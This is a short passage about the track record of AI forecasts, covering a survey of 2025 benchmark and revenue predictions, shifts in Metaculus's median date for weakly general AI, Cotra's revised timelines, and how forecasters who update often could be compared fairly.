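Other groups have been too optimistic on some measures and too cautious on others. In a survey of forecasts for 2025 that the AI Futures Project cites, respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best was 81%. They also expected leading AI companies to earn only about half as much revenue as those companies went on to earn.

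On Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions, the median date for a "weakly general" AI moved from the 2040s in early 2022 to the late 2020s about a year later, and has since moved slightly later. Cotra also revised her forecast over the same period, and *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post, notes that an update had brought her median to about 2040.

Revising a forecast is good practice, but it makes forecasters' accuracy harder to compare. If transformative AI arrives in 2032, Cotra's 2020 median will have been 20 years too late and her 2022 median eight years too late, while the last forecast from a site that updates daily will have been nearly right. A fair comparison would use forecasts made in the same year or score each forecaster's whole series, so that someone who published once in 2020 isn't judged against people who had seen five more years of developments.
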